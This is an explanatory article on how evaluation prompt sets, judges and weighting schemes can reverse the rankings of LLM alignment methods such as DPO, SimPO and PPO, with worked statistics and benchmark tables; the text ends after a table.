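# How the choice of evaluation prompts changes the ranking of alignment methods

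## What is compared when alignment methods are ranked?

Alignment methods are procedures for training a language model, after pretraining, to give answers that fit human preferences or stated goals. A paper that introduces a new method usually claims that it beats older ones, and the evidence is usually an average score over a fixed set of test prompts. The ranking can change when a different set is used. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) compares nine methods for training the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model. It reports each method's win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge, here GPT-4 Turbo, prefers the method's answer to a fixed comparison answer. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 general requests, DPO scored 18.2% and its variant R-DPO scored 17.6%, with both figures corrected for answer length. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder and more technical requests, R-DPO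 scored 17.2% and DPO scored 15.9%.

A rank reversal like this could mean that R-DPO is better than DPO on technical prompts and worse on general ones, or that the two methods are about equally good and chance decides the order on each set. Chance is enough to explain the reversal for this pair. On Arena-Hard, the 95% confidence intervals overlap (14.1 to 18.1 for DPO and 15.7 to 18.5 for R-DPO), and on AlpacaEval 2, the gap of 0.6 points is smaller than the standard deviation of either win rate, 1.1. Both gaps have since changed sign. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, retrained the methods on the same base model, and R-DPO led on AlpacaEval 2 by 19.5% to 19.2%. They also rescored Meng and colleagues' released models on Arena-Hard with a newer judge, GPT-4.1, and DPO led by 16.3% to 14.5%.

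### The methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained model to imitate example answers. The resulting model is the usual starting point for the other methods and the baseline they are expected to outperform.

The classic next step uses a reward model, a network that learns to score answers from people's judgements of which of two answers is better. The language model then writes answers, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead samples several answers per prompt and rewards each by how its score compares with the group's average. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, class PPO and GRPO as online methods because both learn from answers that the model writes during training. In their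 standard form, the methods below are offline, meaning that they learn from a fixed dataset of preferences.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. The objective that PPO pursues, reward minus a drift penalty, has a known best solution. Solving it backwards expresses the reward of an answer through the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give it, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so the prompt term cancels. What is left is a loss that developers can minimise directly:

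$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \big[ \log \sigma \big( \beta\, d(y_w) - \beta\, d(y_l) \big) \big], \qquad d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the preferred ("winning") answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\mathcal{D}$ is the preference dataset and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same for a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. The log-ratio $d(y)$ measures how much training has raised or lowered the log-probability of an answer. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the positive constant $\beta$ sets the scale. At the start of training the two models assign the same probabilities, so the bracket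 is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3, with $\beta = 0.1$ the bracket becomes 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47.

Simple preference optimization (SimPO) removes the reference model and works with the average log-probability per token, a token being a word or piece of a word:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \big[ \log \sigma \big( \beta\, a(y_w) - \beta\, a(y_l) - \gamma \big) \big], \qquad a(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

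The new symbols are $|y|$, the number of tokens in an answer; $a(y)$, its average log-probability per token; and $\gamma$, a margin by which the preferred answer should win. For example, a preferred answer of 100 tokens with log-probability −100 averages −1.0 per token, and a rejected answer of 200 tokens with log-probability −240 averages −1.2. The preferred answer is already likelier per token, but with the values Meng and colleagues used for this Llama model, $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the bracket is still −0.6. It turns positive only when the per-token gap exceeds 0.5. Meng and colleagues made the change because they found that, after DPO training, the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

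The remaining methods are mostly variations on these losses. R-DPO adds a term based on the two answers' lengths to DPO's bracket, to keep the model from gaining just by writing longer answers. Identity preference optimization (IPO) guards against overfitting by replacing the logistic loss with a squared one, which pulls the difference between the two log-ratios toward a fixed target. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only single answers labeled good or bad, and it weighs gains and losses differently, as people do according to prospect theory. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines the SFT loss with a term that raises the odds of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and it needs no reference model.

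### From prompts to a ranking

Papers rank alignment methods by the scores of the models trained with them, but those scores also depend on other training decisions. Meng and colleagues searched four learning rates for every method, plus the method's own settings, and warned that earlier papers may have tuned their baselines too little. They also started ORPO from an SFT model, although ORPO can skip that stage, because it scored better that way. These decisions are reasonable, but another team could reasonably make different ones, which could change the ranking.

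Once the models are trained, the experimenter picks the evaluation prompts, usually by taking a whole published set. That choice also fixes the proportion of prompts from each domain, difficulty level or source.

Next, each model writes its answers, and the experimenter decides how much randomness to allow. On AlpacaEval 2, Meng and colleagues sampled from the Llama models at a temperature of 0.9 (higher temperatures give more varied text). For the base model, they tried five temperatures with DPO alone and used the chosen one for every method, which if anything favours DPO. On Arena-Hard, they always took the most likely next token.

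The experimenter then scores the answers. For a mathematics problem, a program can compare the final answer with a key. An open-ended request has no key, so a person, a language model or a reward model has to judge the answer. The experimenter must decide whether the judge rates one answer or compares two, whose answer serves as the comparison, and what instructions the judge follows.

Each method's scores must then be combined into one number. A plain average counts every prompt equally, so a domain with twice as many prompts has twice the influence. AlpacaEval 2 offers both a raw win rate and a length-controlled one. *RainbowPO* (2024) explains that the length-controlled rate comes from a regression that separates the effect of answer length from the judge's preference. The choice between the two rates can change the ranking. In Meng and colleagues' results for an instruction-tuned Mistral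 model, CPO (contrastive preference optimization, another method without a reference model) beats DPO by 28.8% to 24.9% on the raw win rate but loses by 23.8% to 26.8% on the length-controlled one, although both rates are based on the same answers and judgements.

In the last step, ranking, the experimenter decides how large a gap must be to place one method above another. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) ranks its own method first on AlpacaEval 2, with a raw win rate of 25.15% against 24.60% for DPO. That gap of 0.55 points is smaller than the standard deviation of about 1.3 points that Meng and colleagues report for win rates of that size.

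The reversal between DPO and R-DPO is a poor test of how prompts alone affect rankings, because AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard also differ in decoding and in the comparison answer. The length correction does not explain the reversal, since DPO also leads on AlpacaEval 2's raw win rate, by 15.5% to 14.4%.

### The usual prompt sets

Six sets recur in this literature. A judge scores the first three in the table, and a program scores the rest.

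| Prompt set | Size | Content | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | General requests from five older datasets | Judge compares with GPT-4 Turbo's answer; raw or length-controlled win rate |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | Hard, mostly technical requests | Judge compares with an early GPT-4's answer; win rate |
| MT-Bench | 80 | Two-turn conversations in eight categories | Judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 |
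| IFEval | 541 | Requests with checkable constraints, such as a minimum word count | Program checks each constraint |
| GSM8K | 1,319 (test part) | Grade-school word problems | Final answer against a key |
| MATH | 5,000 (test part) | Competition mathematics | Final answer against a key |

Arena-Hard is deliberately difficult. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* describes how language models pick out challenging prompts for it from large collections of real conversations, including those from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers. Arena-Hard's designers also assessed the set by how well it separates models. Because the prompts are not a random sample of what users ask, a win on Arena-Hard is stronger evidence of performance on hard requests than on requests in general. Meng and colleagues found that MT-Bench, by contrast, hardly separated the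 methods at all, and they suspected that small differences in its scores were random.

Papers from 2026 still use these sets. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) uses all three judged sets, with the original version of Arena-Hard. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses AlpacaEval 2 for its main comparison, while *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) compares DPO, SimPO and other methods on GSM8K, MATH and other tests with answer keys. Such papers may have no test in common.

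The judges have changed more than the prompts. Qu and colleagues report that OpenAI has retired the GPT-4 Turbo version used for the published Arena-Hard scores, and they left Arena-Hard out of their main evaluation for that reason. The retirement also matters for AlpacaEval 2, because *alpaca eval*, a documentation page for the EvalScope evaluation toolkit, lists the same model as the default judge. Some researchers have moved to open models. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to judge Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, and reports AlpacaEval 2 results twice, once with GPT-4 as the judge and once with Llama. Arena-Hard also has a second version, with 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, for which SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena* lists GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges.

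Two scores with the same benchmark name are therefore not necessarily comparable. When Qu and colleagues scored the released Llama models on the original Arena-Hard prompts with GPT-4.1, the plain SFT model came first with 26.4%, ahead of every preference-trained model they tested. In Meng and colleagues' table, it had come last with 3.3%. A jump that large suggests that something besides the judge differed, perhaps how the models produced their answers. Qu and colleagues did not isolate a cause, but they concluded that the old and new scores may not be comparable.

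### New prompts, new wording and new instructions to the judge

Evaluation prompts can change in several ways, and research on "prompt sensitivity" is mostly about a different kind of change from the one that matters most for comparing alignment methods.

Selecting different prompts changes which questions the average covers. If one method is better at code and another at advice, a set with more code favours the first. A set with more advice can correctly give the opposite ranking, so the disagreement is about the target distribution, the population of prompts for which the claim is meant to hold. Qu and colleagues' scores may show this. With GPT-4.1 as judge throughout, SimPO scores 20.1% and DPO 16.3% on the old Arena-Hard prompts, but on the new hard prompts SimPO scores 1.8% and DPO 2.3%. However, the comparison answers also changed, and the confidence intervals overlap on the new prompts.

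Rewording changes only the form of the questions. A reversal in the ranking is harder to defend here, because the order should not depend on stray punctuation. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) ranked six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families on each of a series of standard tests, then ranked them again after one change that left the correct answer intact. The order changed in 63% of cases.

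Most of these changes were edits such as typos, extra spaces, an added persona and padding around the prompt, rather than ordinary rewordings. Paraphrasing disturbed the rankings less than some of the padding did. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the rankings before and after a paraphrase had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation fell to 0.67 when the prompt was padded with quotation marks and to 0.63 when it was padded with new lines. Padding can even reverse the order of two models. Averaged over six multiple-choice tests, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model normally beats the 4-billion one by 78.5% to 75.7%, but it loses by 62.0% to 68.5% with five quotation marks at each end of the prompt.

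The 63% figure does not apply directly to alignment methods. It counts any swap in rank among six models, including swaps between nearly tied models, and Romanou and colleagues ran each variant only once, so some swaps are probably due to chance. Their models also differ in size and family, whereas a comparison of alignment methods starts from one base model. Rankings of models trained from the same base could be more stable, because the same odd formatting may lower all their scores, or less stable, because their scores often differ by only a point or two.

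An experimenter can change the judge's instructions while keeping the prompts and answers fixed, for example by telling the judge to put accuracy before style and rerunning it on the stored answers. If two methods then swap ranks, the swap reflects a change in what counts as a better answer, or inconsistency in how the judge applies its instructions.

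## How can new prompts reverse a ranking when the models stay the same?

A ranking can reverse on new prompts, as with DPO and R-DPO, because the methods have different strengths or because they perform so similarly that chance decides their order. A reversal caused by different strengths is real and will recur on other large sets with the same mix of prompts, while one caused by chance may well disappear on the next set. A table of average scores can look the same in both cases.

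### Changing the mix of domains

Take a prompt set that covers $K$ domains. Let $w_k$ be the share of prompts that come from domain $k$, and let $d_k$ be A's average score minus B's on the prompts from that domain. The overall difference between the methods is then

$$\Delta = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, d_k, \qquad w_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

The shares are never negative and add up to 1, so $\Delta$ always lies between the smallest and the largest domain difference. If A leads in every domain, it therefore leads overall whatever the mix. A new mix can reverse the order only if A leads in some domains and B leads in others.

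Suppose that A beats B by 6 points on chat but trails by 4 points on mathematics and by 1 point on safety. Three mixes give these results:

| Chat share | Mathematics share | Safety share | A minus B overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | +0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | +2.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.4 |

In the last row, for example, the sum is 0.2 × 6 − 0.6 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = −1.4. Both methods are the same in every row. If the set contains only chat and mathematics prompts, and $c$ is the share of chat prompts, the difference is $6c - 4(1-c) = 10c - 4$, so the ranking reverses when chat falls below 40% of the set.

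Economists have the same problem when they rank countries. The United Nations' Human Development Index averages scores for health, education and income, which are weighted equally by convention. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) proved in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* that one country stays ahead of another under every possible weighting only if it scores at least as high on every component. In the 2004 data, Australia led Sweden and Ireland led Canada by the same margin, about 0.006. Australia was ahead on all three components, so no weighting can put Sweden first. Ireland was behind Canada on health, and shifting 5 percentage points of weight from each of the other two components to health puts Canada ahead. The size of an overall lead is therefore a poor guide to how well it will survive a change in weights.

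Rankings of close competitors are especially easy to reverse. Foster and colleagues found that about 70% of pairwise comparisons across all 177 countries keep the same order under any reweighting, but only 4 of the 45 comparisons among the top ten do. Alignment methods applied to the same base model are probably more like the top ten than the full list, since their overall scores are often close.

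Requiring a ranking to hold at every possible mix is strict, because nobody would judge general-purpose methods on safety prompts alone. Seth and McGillivray instead start from an agreed minimum and maximum weight for each component and test whether a ranking holds within those limits. If everyone in the example agreed that chat should make up 40% to 60% of the set and mathematics 20% to 40%, A would win at every permitted mix, with its smallest lead, 0.6 points, at 40% chat, 40% mathematics and 20% safety. Without such limits, a small change from equal weights is enough to erase A's lead, which disappears once the mathematics share rises from 33.3% to 38.5% and the other two shrink equally.

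The formula is exact for plain averages, such as accuracy or a raw win rate, but only approximate for AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate, which comes from a regression on the whole set. The formula also treats each $d_k$ as fixed, although a domain contains a mixture of different kinds of prompts. If A is better at algebra and B at geometry, a new mathematics set with more geometry changes the mathematics difference. Each prompt could be treated as its own domain, but effects on single prompts are much harder to estimate.

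### Redrawing the prompts by chance

Suppose that A and B have the same true score on the target distribution. On any finite set of prompts, one will almost always score slightly higher by chance. Two independently drawn sets will therefore rank them in opposite orders half the time.

A small true difference does not help much. Let A be better by $\delta$ points, let $N$ be the number of prompts and let $\sigma_D$ be the standard deviation, from prompt to prompt, of the difference between the two methods' scores. The observed gap then varies around $\delta$ with a standard error of $\sigma_D/\sqrt{N}$. As Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, points out, $\sigma_D$ is smaller when both models succeed and fail on the same prompts, because shared difficulty cancels out of the comparison. By the normal approximation, the probability that a set puts A first is

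$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{N}}{\sigma_D}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two independent sets disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. With 400 prompts and $\sigma_D = 40$ points, the standard error is 2 points and the probabilities are as follows:

| True gap (points) | One set puts the better method first | Two sets disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no better method) | 50% |
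| 1 | 69% | 43% |
| 2 | 84% | 27% |
| 4 | 98% | 4% |

Quadrupling the number of prompts halves the standard error, so a 1-point gap on 1,600 prompts is as easy to detect as a 2-point gap on 400.

Tests on real models show the same pattern. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measures how often a small part of a benchmark orders two models as the whole benchmark does. For models 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, no way of choosing 10 questions gave the right order more than 65% of the time. With 500 questions, even random choice was right more than 90% of the time. The paper also compares 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters each, which is closer to a comparison of alignment methods. In that group, 21% of pairs were within 2 points of each other, and most ways of choosing 1,000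 questions still ordered those pairs correctly less than 80% of the time.

Comparing more methods creates more chances for a reversal, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of methods. The nine methods in Meng and colleagues' comparison form 36 pairs. If all nine were equally good, the rankings from two independent prompt sets would differ on an average of 18 pairs, and the same method would come first in both only one time in nine.

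The winner's score would also be too high, because coming first partly reflects luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, call this the winner's curse. As a rough estimate, if nine equally good methods had independent scoring errors with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the figure Meng and colleagues report for DPO on AlpacaEval 2, the top score would exceed the method's true score by 1.6 points on average, compared with 0.6 points for two methods. In practice the excess is smaller, because the methods answer the same prompts and their errors are partly correlated.

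Xu and colleagues estimated how unstable published rankings are by repeatedly resampling each benchmark's tasks and ranking the models again. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software engineering tasks and 173 entries, the two tied leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of resamples, and the third-place entry came first in 26.4%. These figures probably overstate the instability slightly, because each resample had only 268 tasks. Still, 12 of the 14 benchmarks had more than one entry in the leading group, which they define by overlapping ranges of plausible ranks.

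On AlpacaEval 2, the leading group had only 3 of 208 models, but the prompt set may be worse at separating alignment methods. A public leaderboard includes models of very different ability, which are easier to tell apart than versions of one base model.

### Telling the two causes apart

Both causes can affect the same comparison, so an experimenter who changes the mix of prompts needs to know how many reversals chance alone would produce. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) measured this on five benchmarks with known answers. They looked for questions that favour some model families, such as Llama or Qwen, over others of equal overall ability. They then kept the half of each benchmark's questions that favoured particular families least, and rescored the models. For comparison, they scored the models on 1,000 random subsets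 of the same size, with the same balance of subjects and difficulty.

The table shows how often two models from different families changed places when they had started within one point of each other:

| Benchmark | Reversals on the selected half | Median on random subsets |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
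| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On WinoGrande, a third of the close pairs reversed when the composition changed, but random selection reversed just as many, so this result is not strong evidence that composition matters. On the other four benchmarks, composition had an effect well beyond chance. Zheng and Yang chose the questions using models from one group of publishers and tested the rankings on models from another, so the selection could not depend on chance patterns in the tested models' answers.

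Alignment methods usually share a base model, so Zheng and Yang's comparisons within a family are more relevant here. On the same four benchmarks, close pairs within a family reversed about 10 percentage points more often after selection than on random subsets. This effect is substantial, though smaller than between families, and it is concentrated among near ties. The overall rankings before and after selection correlated at 0.90 to 0.95.

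Whether a reversal is real or only apparent also depends on what the experimenter treats as a random sample. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) compared 15 models on 57 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The order of the models looked settled when they treated every answer as a separate observation, but when they treated the subjects as a sample from a larger population, the uncertainty intervals overlapped and any of three models could have been fourth. The average scores were the same in both analyses. The second ranking is less certain because the models' relative strengths vary by subject, so new subjects could change the order.

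Kotawala found something similar among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, where the benchmark could not reliably separate four of the nine pairs of neighbours in the ranking. That number rose to six when Kotawala allowed for results that vary together within a subject. A difference between domains is thus a real effect if the claim is about a stated mix of domains, but a source of chance variation if it is about domains in general.

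### An early study of prompt weights

Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, gave an early demonstration that prompt weights can change a ranking. The team, from Microsoft, compared general models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 rather than alignment methods. They used four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Test prompts | Models |
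|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Decide whether a statement follows from a passage | 1,200 | 12 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the likeliest continuation of a scene | 1,005 | 13 |
| CommonsenseQA | Answer multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge | 1,221 | 14 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Summarise a news story | 1,150 | 8 |

Answers on the first three are right or wrong. For the summaries, Ailem and colleagues used ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary.

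They first tested whether the prompts in a benchmark are related, meaning that the same models succeed on them. They listed every model's result on each prompt and measured how similar these lists were across prompts. They then shuffled each model's results across the prompts, which leaves its average unchanged but breaks any link between one model's successes and another's. The real lists were more similar than the shuffled ones on most measures, often with p-values of about 0.001.

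One set of exceptions involves the average Hamming similarity, which counts the models with the same result on two prompts. On the three right-or-wrong benchmarks, it gave p-values of 0.52 to 0.60. Shuffling cannot change this average, because it depends only on how many prompts each model got right, so the test could not have found anything.

The other tests show that results are related across prompts, but they don't show that different prompts favour different models. If some prompts are simply harder than others, all models will tend to fail on the same ones, and the shuffled lists will differ from the real ones. A benchmark that measures a single skill at several levels of difficulty would therefore pass these tests, even if no reweighting by domain could reverse its ranking.

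Ailem and colleagues clustered the prompts by how similar their lists of results were, then reweighted them in three ways. They kept only the most central prompt of each cluster, gave more weight to prompts far from the centre, or gave more weight to prompts near it. Some models moved by as much as five places in the ranking.

These shifts are hard to interpret because the clusters come from the results of the models being ranked. If one weak model happens to get a few prompts right that all the others get wrong, those prompts may form their own cluster. When only the central prompts count, that cluster has as much influence as a much larger one on which the strong models did well. The new weights then reflect patterns of success, some of them accidental, and may not match any mix of prompts a user would send. Keeping only the central prompts also shrinks the benchmark, which adds noise.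 Zheng and Yang note that the study had neither held-out validation nor matched random controls, so there is no way to tell how many of the five places could be due to chance.

### What 100,000 random weightings can detect

Ailem and colleagues drew 100,000 random sets of prompt weights for each benchmark, sampling uniformly from all the ways to divide a total weight of 1 between the prompts. The top two models changed order in about half of the weightings on ANLI, but in fewer than 0.01% on CNN/Daily Mail. Ailem and colleagues present this as showing how models perform over all possible prompt weights. The results suggest that the ranking depends heavily on the mix of prompts for ANLI and hardly at all for CNN/Daily Mail.

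A simpler reading is that the 100,000 weightings do nearly the same thing as redrawing the benchmark's own prompts 100,000 times. Drawing weights in this way is a standard statistical procedure called the Bayesian bootstrap, which Donald Rubin introduced in 1981. Lopes, Polson and Sokolov (2026) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification* that it draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1, which is the uniform distribution over all possible sets of weights. For statistics such as averages, it agrees in large samples with the ordinary bootstrap, which redraws the observations at random with replacement.

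The mathematics shows what the share of reversals measures. Let $D_i$ be the difference between two models' scores on prompt $i$, $\bar{D}$ its plain average over $n$ prompts, and $w_i$ the random weight of prompt $i$. The weighted difference has

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i D_i\Big] = \bar{D}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}\Big[\sum_i w_i D_i\Big] = \frac{1}{n+1}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (D_i-\bar{D})^2$$

The variance is almost exactly the usual squared standard error (SE) of the average difference. The share of reversals is therefore about $\Phi(-|\bar{D}|/\text{SE})$, which depends only on the ratio of the observed gap to its standard error. A share near one half, as for the top two models on ANLI, means that the gap is close to zero relative to its standard error, so those models were statistically tied. A share below 0.01% means that the gap is more than 3.7 standard errors.

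Randomly reweighting the prompts hardly tests the effect of changing the mix of domains. Each prompt's weight varies a great deal, but the variations average out over a large group. If half of 1,200 prompts came from one domain, that domain's total weight would stay between about 47% and 53% in 95% of draws. A weighting that puts 80% on one domain is possible, but 100,000 draws would almost certainly not include one.

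In a hypothetical example, two pairs of models, each with a model A and a model B, are tested on 600 chat prompts and 600 mathematics prompts. Within each domain, the score difference between A and B has a standard deviation of 40 points across prompts. In the first pair, A leads by 6 points on chat and trails by 4 on mathematics. In the second, A leads by 1 point on both. A therefore leads by 1 point overall in each pair, and randomly reweighting the prompts reverses that lead in about 19% of draws for each. If mathematics prompts instead make up 80% of the set, A trails by 2 points in the first pair but still leads by 1 point in the second.

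The ANLI result is therefore evidence of a tie, not of a difference between domains. The models may still differ by domain, since two models with opposite strengths can tie overall. Similarly, the CNN/Daily Mail result shows that the ranking would hold for a fresh sample of similar news stories. It does not show that the ranking would hold for a different mix of topics, even though CNN/Daily Mail was the only one of the four benchmarks where prompts with similar content tended to produce similar results.

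Finding a real reversal on ANLI would require grouping prompts without using the tested models' results. ANLI's prompt writers explained why an earlier model got each prompt wrong, for example by failing at simple arithmetic, and these explanations might be used to form the groups. Ailem and colleagues found that prompts with similar explanations tended to produce similar results, but they did not compare the top two models within such groups. That comparison would have tested directly whether each model had its own strengths.

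## Does the best method change with the task?

Studies can test whether the best method depends on the task by training the same base model with several alignment methods and comparing the resulting models on several tasks. In such studies, a method's lead on the training task often disappears on other tasks. Clear reversals are less common. In these, a method wins on one task and loses on another by more than chance would explain. Some reversals depend on details of the training.

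### Leads that vanish away from the training task

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models with OXRL, a shared codebase in which the offline methods differ only in their loss function. All training used the 7,473 problems in the training set of GSM8K, a grade-school math dataset. SFT used reference solutions, while the preference methods used pairs of the model's own answers. Li also included SGRPO, a version of GRPO that applies its loss token by token.

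The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of the 1.5-billion-parameter models. The last column is the average over three multiple-choice test sets, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge (school science questions).

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | General average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGRPO | 58.00 | 26.58 | 59.48 |
| SFT | 54.36 | 27.04 | 59.08 |
| IPO | 52.24 | – | 59.26 |
| KTO | 51.15 | 26.64 | 59.44 |
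| DPO | 49.08 | 26.50 | 59.24 |
| SimPO | 38.67 | 26.72 | 59.01 |

The five methods with a MATH score span 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on MATH. On the general sets, all six methods score within 0.47 points of each other, and the model they started from scores about the same, at 59.30%.

Li describes the MATH ranking as an inversion, because SGRPO drops from first to fourth and SimPO climbs from last to second. However, the MATH scores are too close to rank. With 5,000 test problems, a score near 27% has a standard error of

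$$\sqrt{\frac{0.27 \times 0.73}{5000}} \approx 0.0063$$

or 0.63 points, which is more than the whole spread. SimPO's lead over SGRPO is 0.14 points, or 7 problems. That would be statistically significant only if there were no more than 12 problems that one model solved and the other did not. Li also scored just one model per method on MATH, so the results leave out the variation between training runs. Even taken at face value, the order does not invert. The rank correlation between GSM8K and MATH is 0, and a full inversion would give −1.

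SGRPO's advantage over DPO on GSM8K does not carry over to MATH. SGRPO leads by 8.9 points on GSM8K but by only 0.08 points on MATH. Even if the two models' errors on MATH were unrelated, the margin of error on the MATH gap would be about 1.7 points, which rules out a lead close to 8.9.

SimPO accounts for more than half of the GSM8K spread, and its settings may partly explain this. Li used $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, so the term inside the sigmoid of SimPO's loss is positive only when the chosen response's average per-token log-probability exceeds the rejected response's by more than 5. Under Meng and colleagues' Llama settings, that threshold is 0.5. SimPO's last place is therefore weak evidence against the method. Without SimPO, the GSM8K spread is 8.9 points, still far larger than the spread on MATH.

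A lead can also vanish when the task stays the same and only the type of text changes. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models on human preferences from a source domain and tested them on both that domain and a new target domain. They used three pairs of domains:

| Task | Source domain | Target domain |
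|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Reddit posts | News articles |
| Helpful answers | Questions to engineers | Questions about cooking |
| Safety | Requests about cybercrime | Requests about violence and physical harm |

One study compared SFT, DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO on two base models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and OLMo 3 (7 billion). For the first two tasks, GPT-5-nano judged each answer against a human-written one. For safety, the study measured the share of answers that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag.

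These are the win rates of four Llama models that learned to summarize from Reddit data alone:

| Method | Reddit posts | News articles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | −31.8 |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | −3.8 |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | −23.5 |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | +15.4 |

DPO leads GRPO by 27.3 points on Reddit posts but trails it by 0.7 on news, the target domain. PPO, GRPO and DPO are within 1.6 points of each other on news, which is close to a tie, as on MATH. DPO still beats SFT on news by 22 points, so some of what it learned transfers.

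Karouzos and colleagues attribute DPO's large drop to its fixed training data. Every training step reinforces whatever distinguishes the preferred Reddit summaries, including features that are useless for news. PPO and GRPO instead learn from new answers the model generates during training. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not separate it from other differences between the methods. For example, DPO's learning rate was ten times GRPO's, which could also have made DPO specialize more. The learning rate probably doesn't explain the whole drop, though, because KTO had a lower rate than either and still lost 38 points when trained without an SFT stage.

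The choice of training data mattered more than the choice of method. In another condition, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote summaries of news articles, and the smaller models were trained to prefer these to the original human ones. SFT scored 83.4% on news, KTO 83.0%, ORPO 82.4% and DPO 78.5%. SFT therefore led DPO by 4.9 points on news, after trailing it by 22 points when the models were trained on Reddit data.

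### Leads that reverse

Among the Llama summarizers, PPO trails SFT by 15.3 points on Reddit posts but leads by 23.6 on news. With OLMo, PPO leads on both, by 5.1 points on Reddit posts and 2.7 on news. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that the Llama model partly forgot the Reddit style because PPO training is unstable. If so, the Llama reversal reflects a training run that hurt performance on Reddit posts, the domain it trained on, more than a particular strength of PPO on news.

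Results changed less on their other two tasks. On the advice questions, win rates changed by no more than about 8 points between engineering and cooking. Part of that stability came from the judge. When they told it to penalize engineering jargon in cooking answers, the SFT and DPO models trained on engineering questions lost 3 to 4 points. On safety, KTO beat DPO in both domains when they trained OLMo on preferences without an SFT stage, scoring 74.5% to 55.2% on cybercrime and 76.5% to 58.1% on violence and physical harm.

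A stronger case for opposite strengths comes from Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, who tested DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO on 13 benchmarks. They trained Mistral models with 7 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a set of about 63,000 pairs of general chat answers. Training began from a pretrained model, from the same model after SFT, or from an instruction-tuned model, which its developers had already trained to follow requests. Accuracy on GSM8K and ARC, in percent, was as follows:

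| Starting model | Test | DPO | IPO | KTO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | GSM8K | 30.6 | 31.3 | 34.7 | 27.9 |
| After SFT | ARC | 61.6 | 59.6 | 57.8 | 54.5 |
| Pretrained | GSM8K | 36.0 | 19.9 | 42.2 | 34.2 |
| Pretrained | ARC | 63.8 | 68.0 | 64.5 | 60.5 |
| Instruction-tuned | GSM8K | 33.6 | 38.1 | 38.3 | 38.5 |
| Instruction-tuned | ARC | 63.5 | 63.1 | 62.7 | 52.4 |

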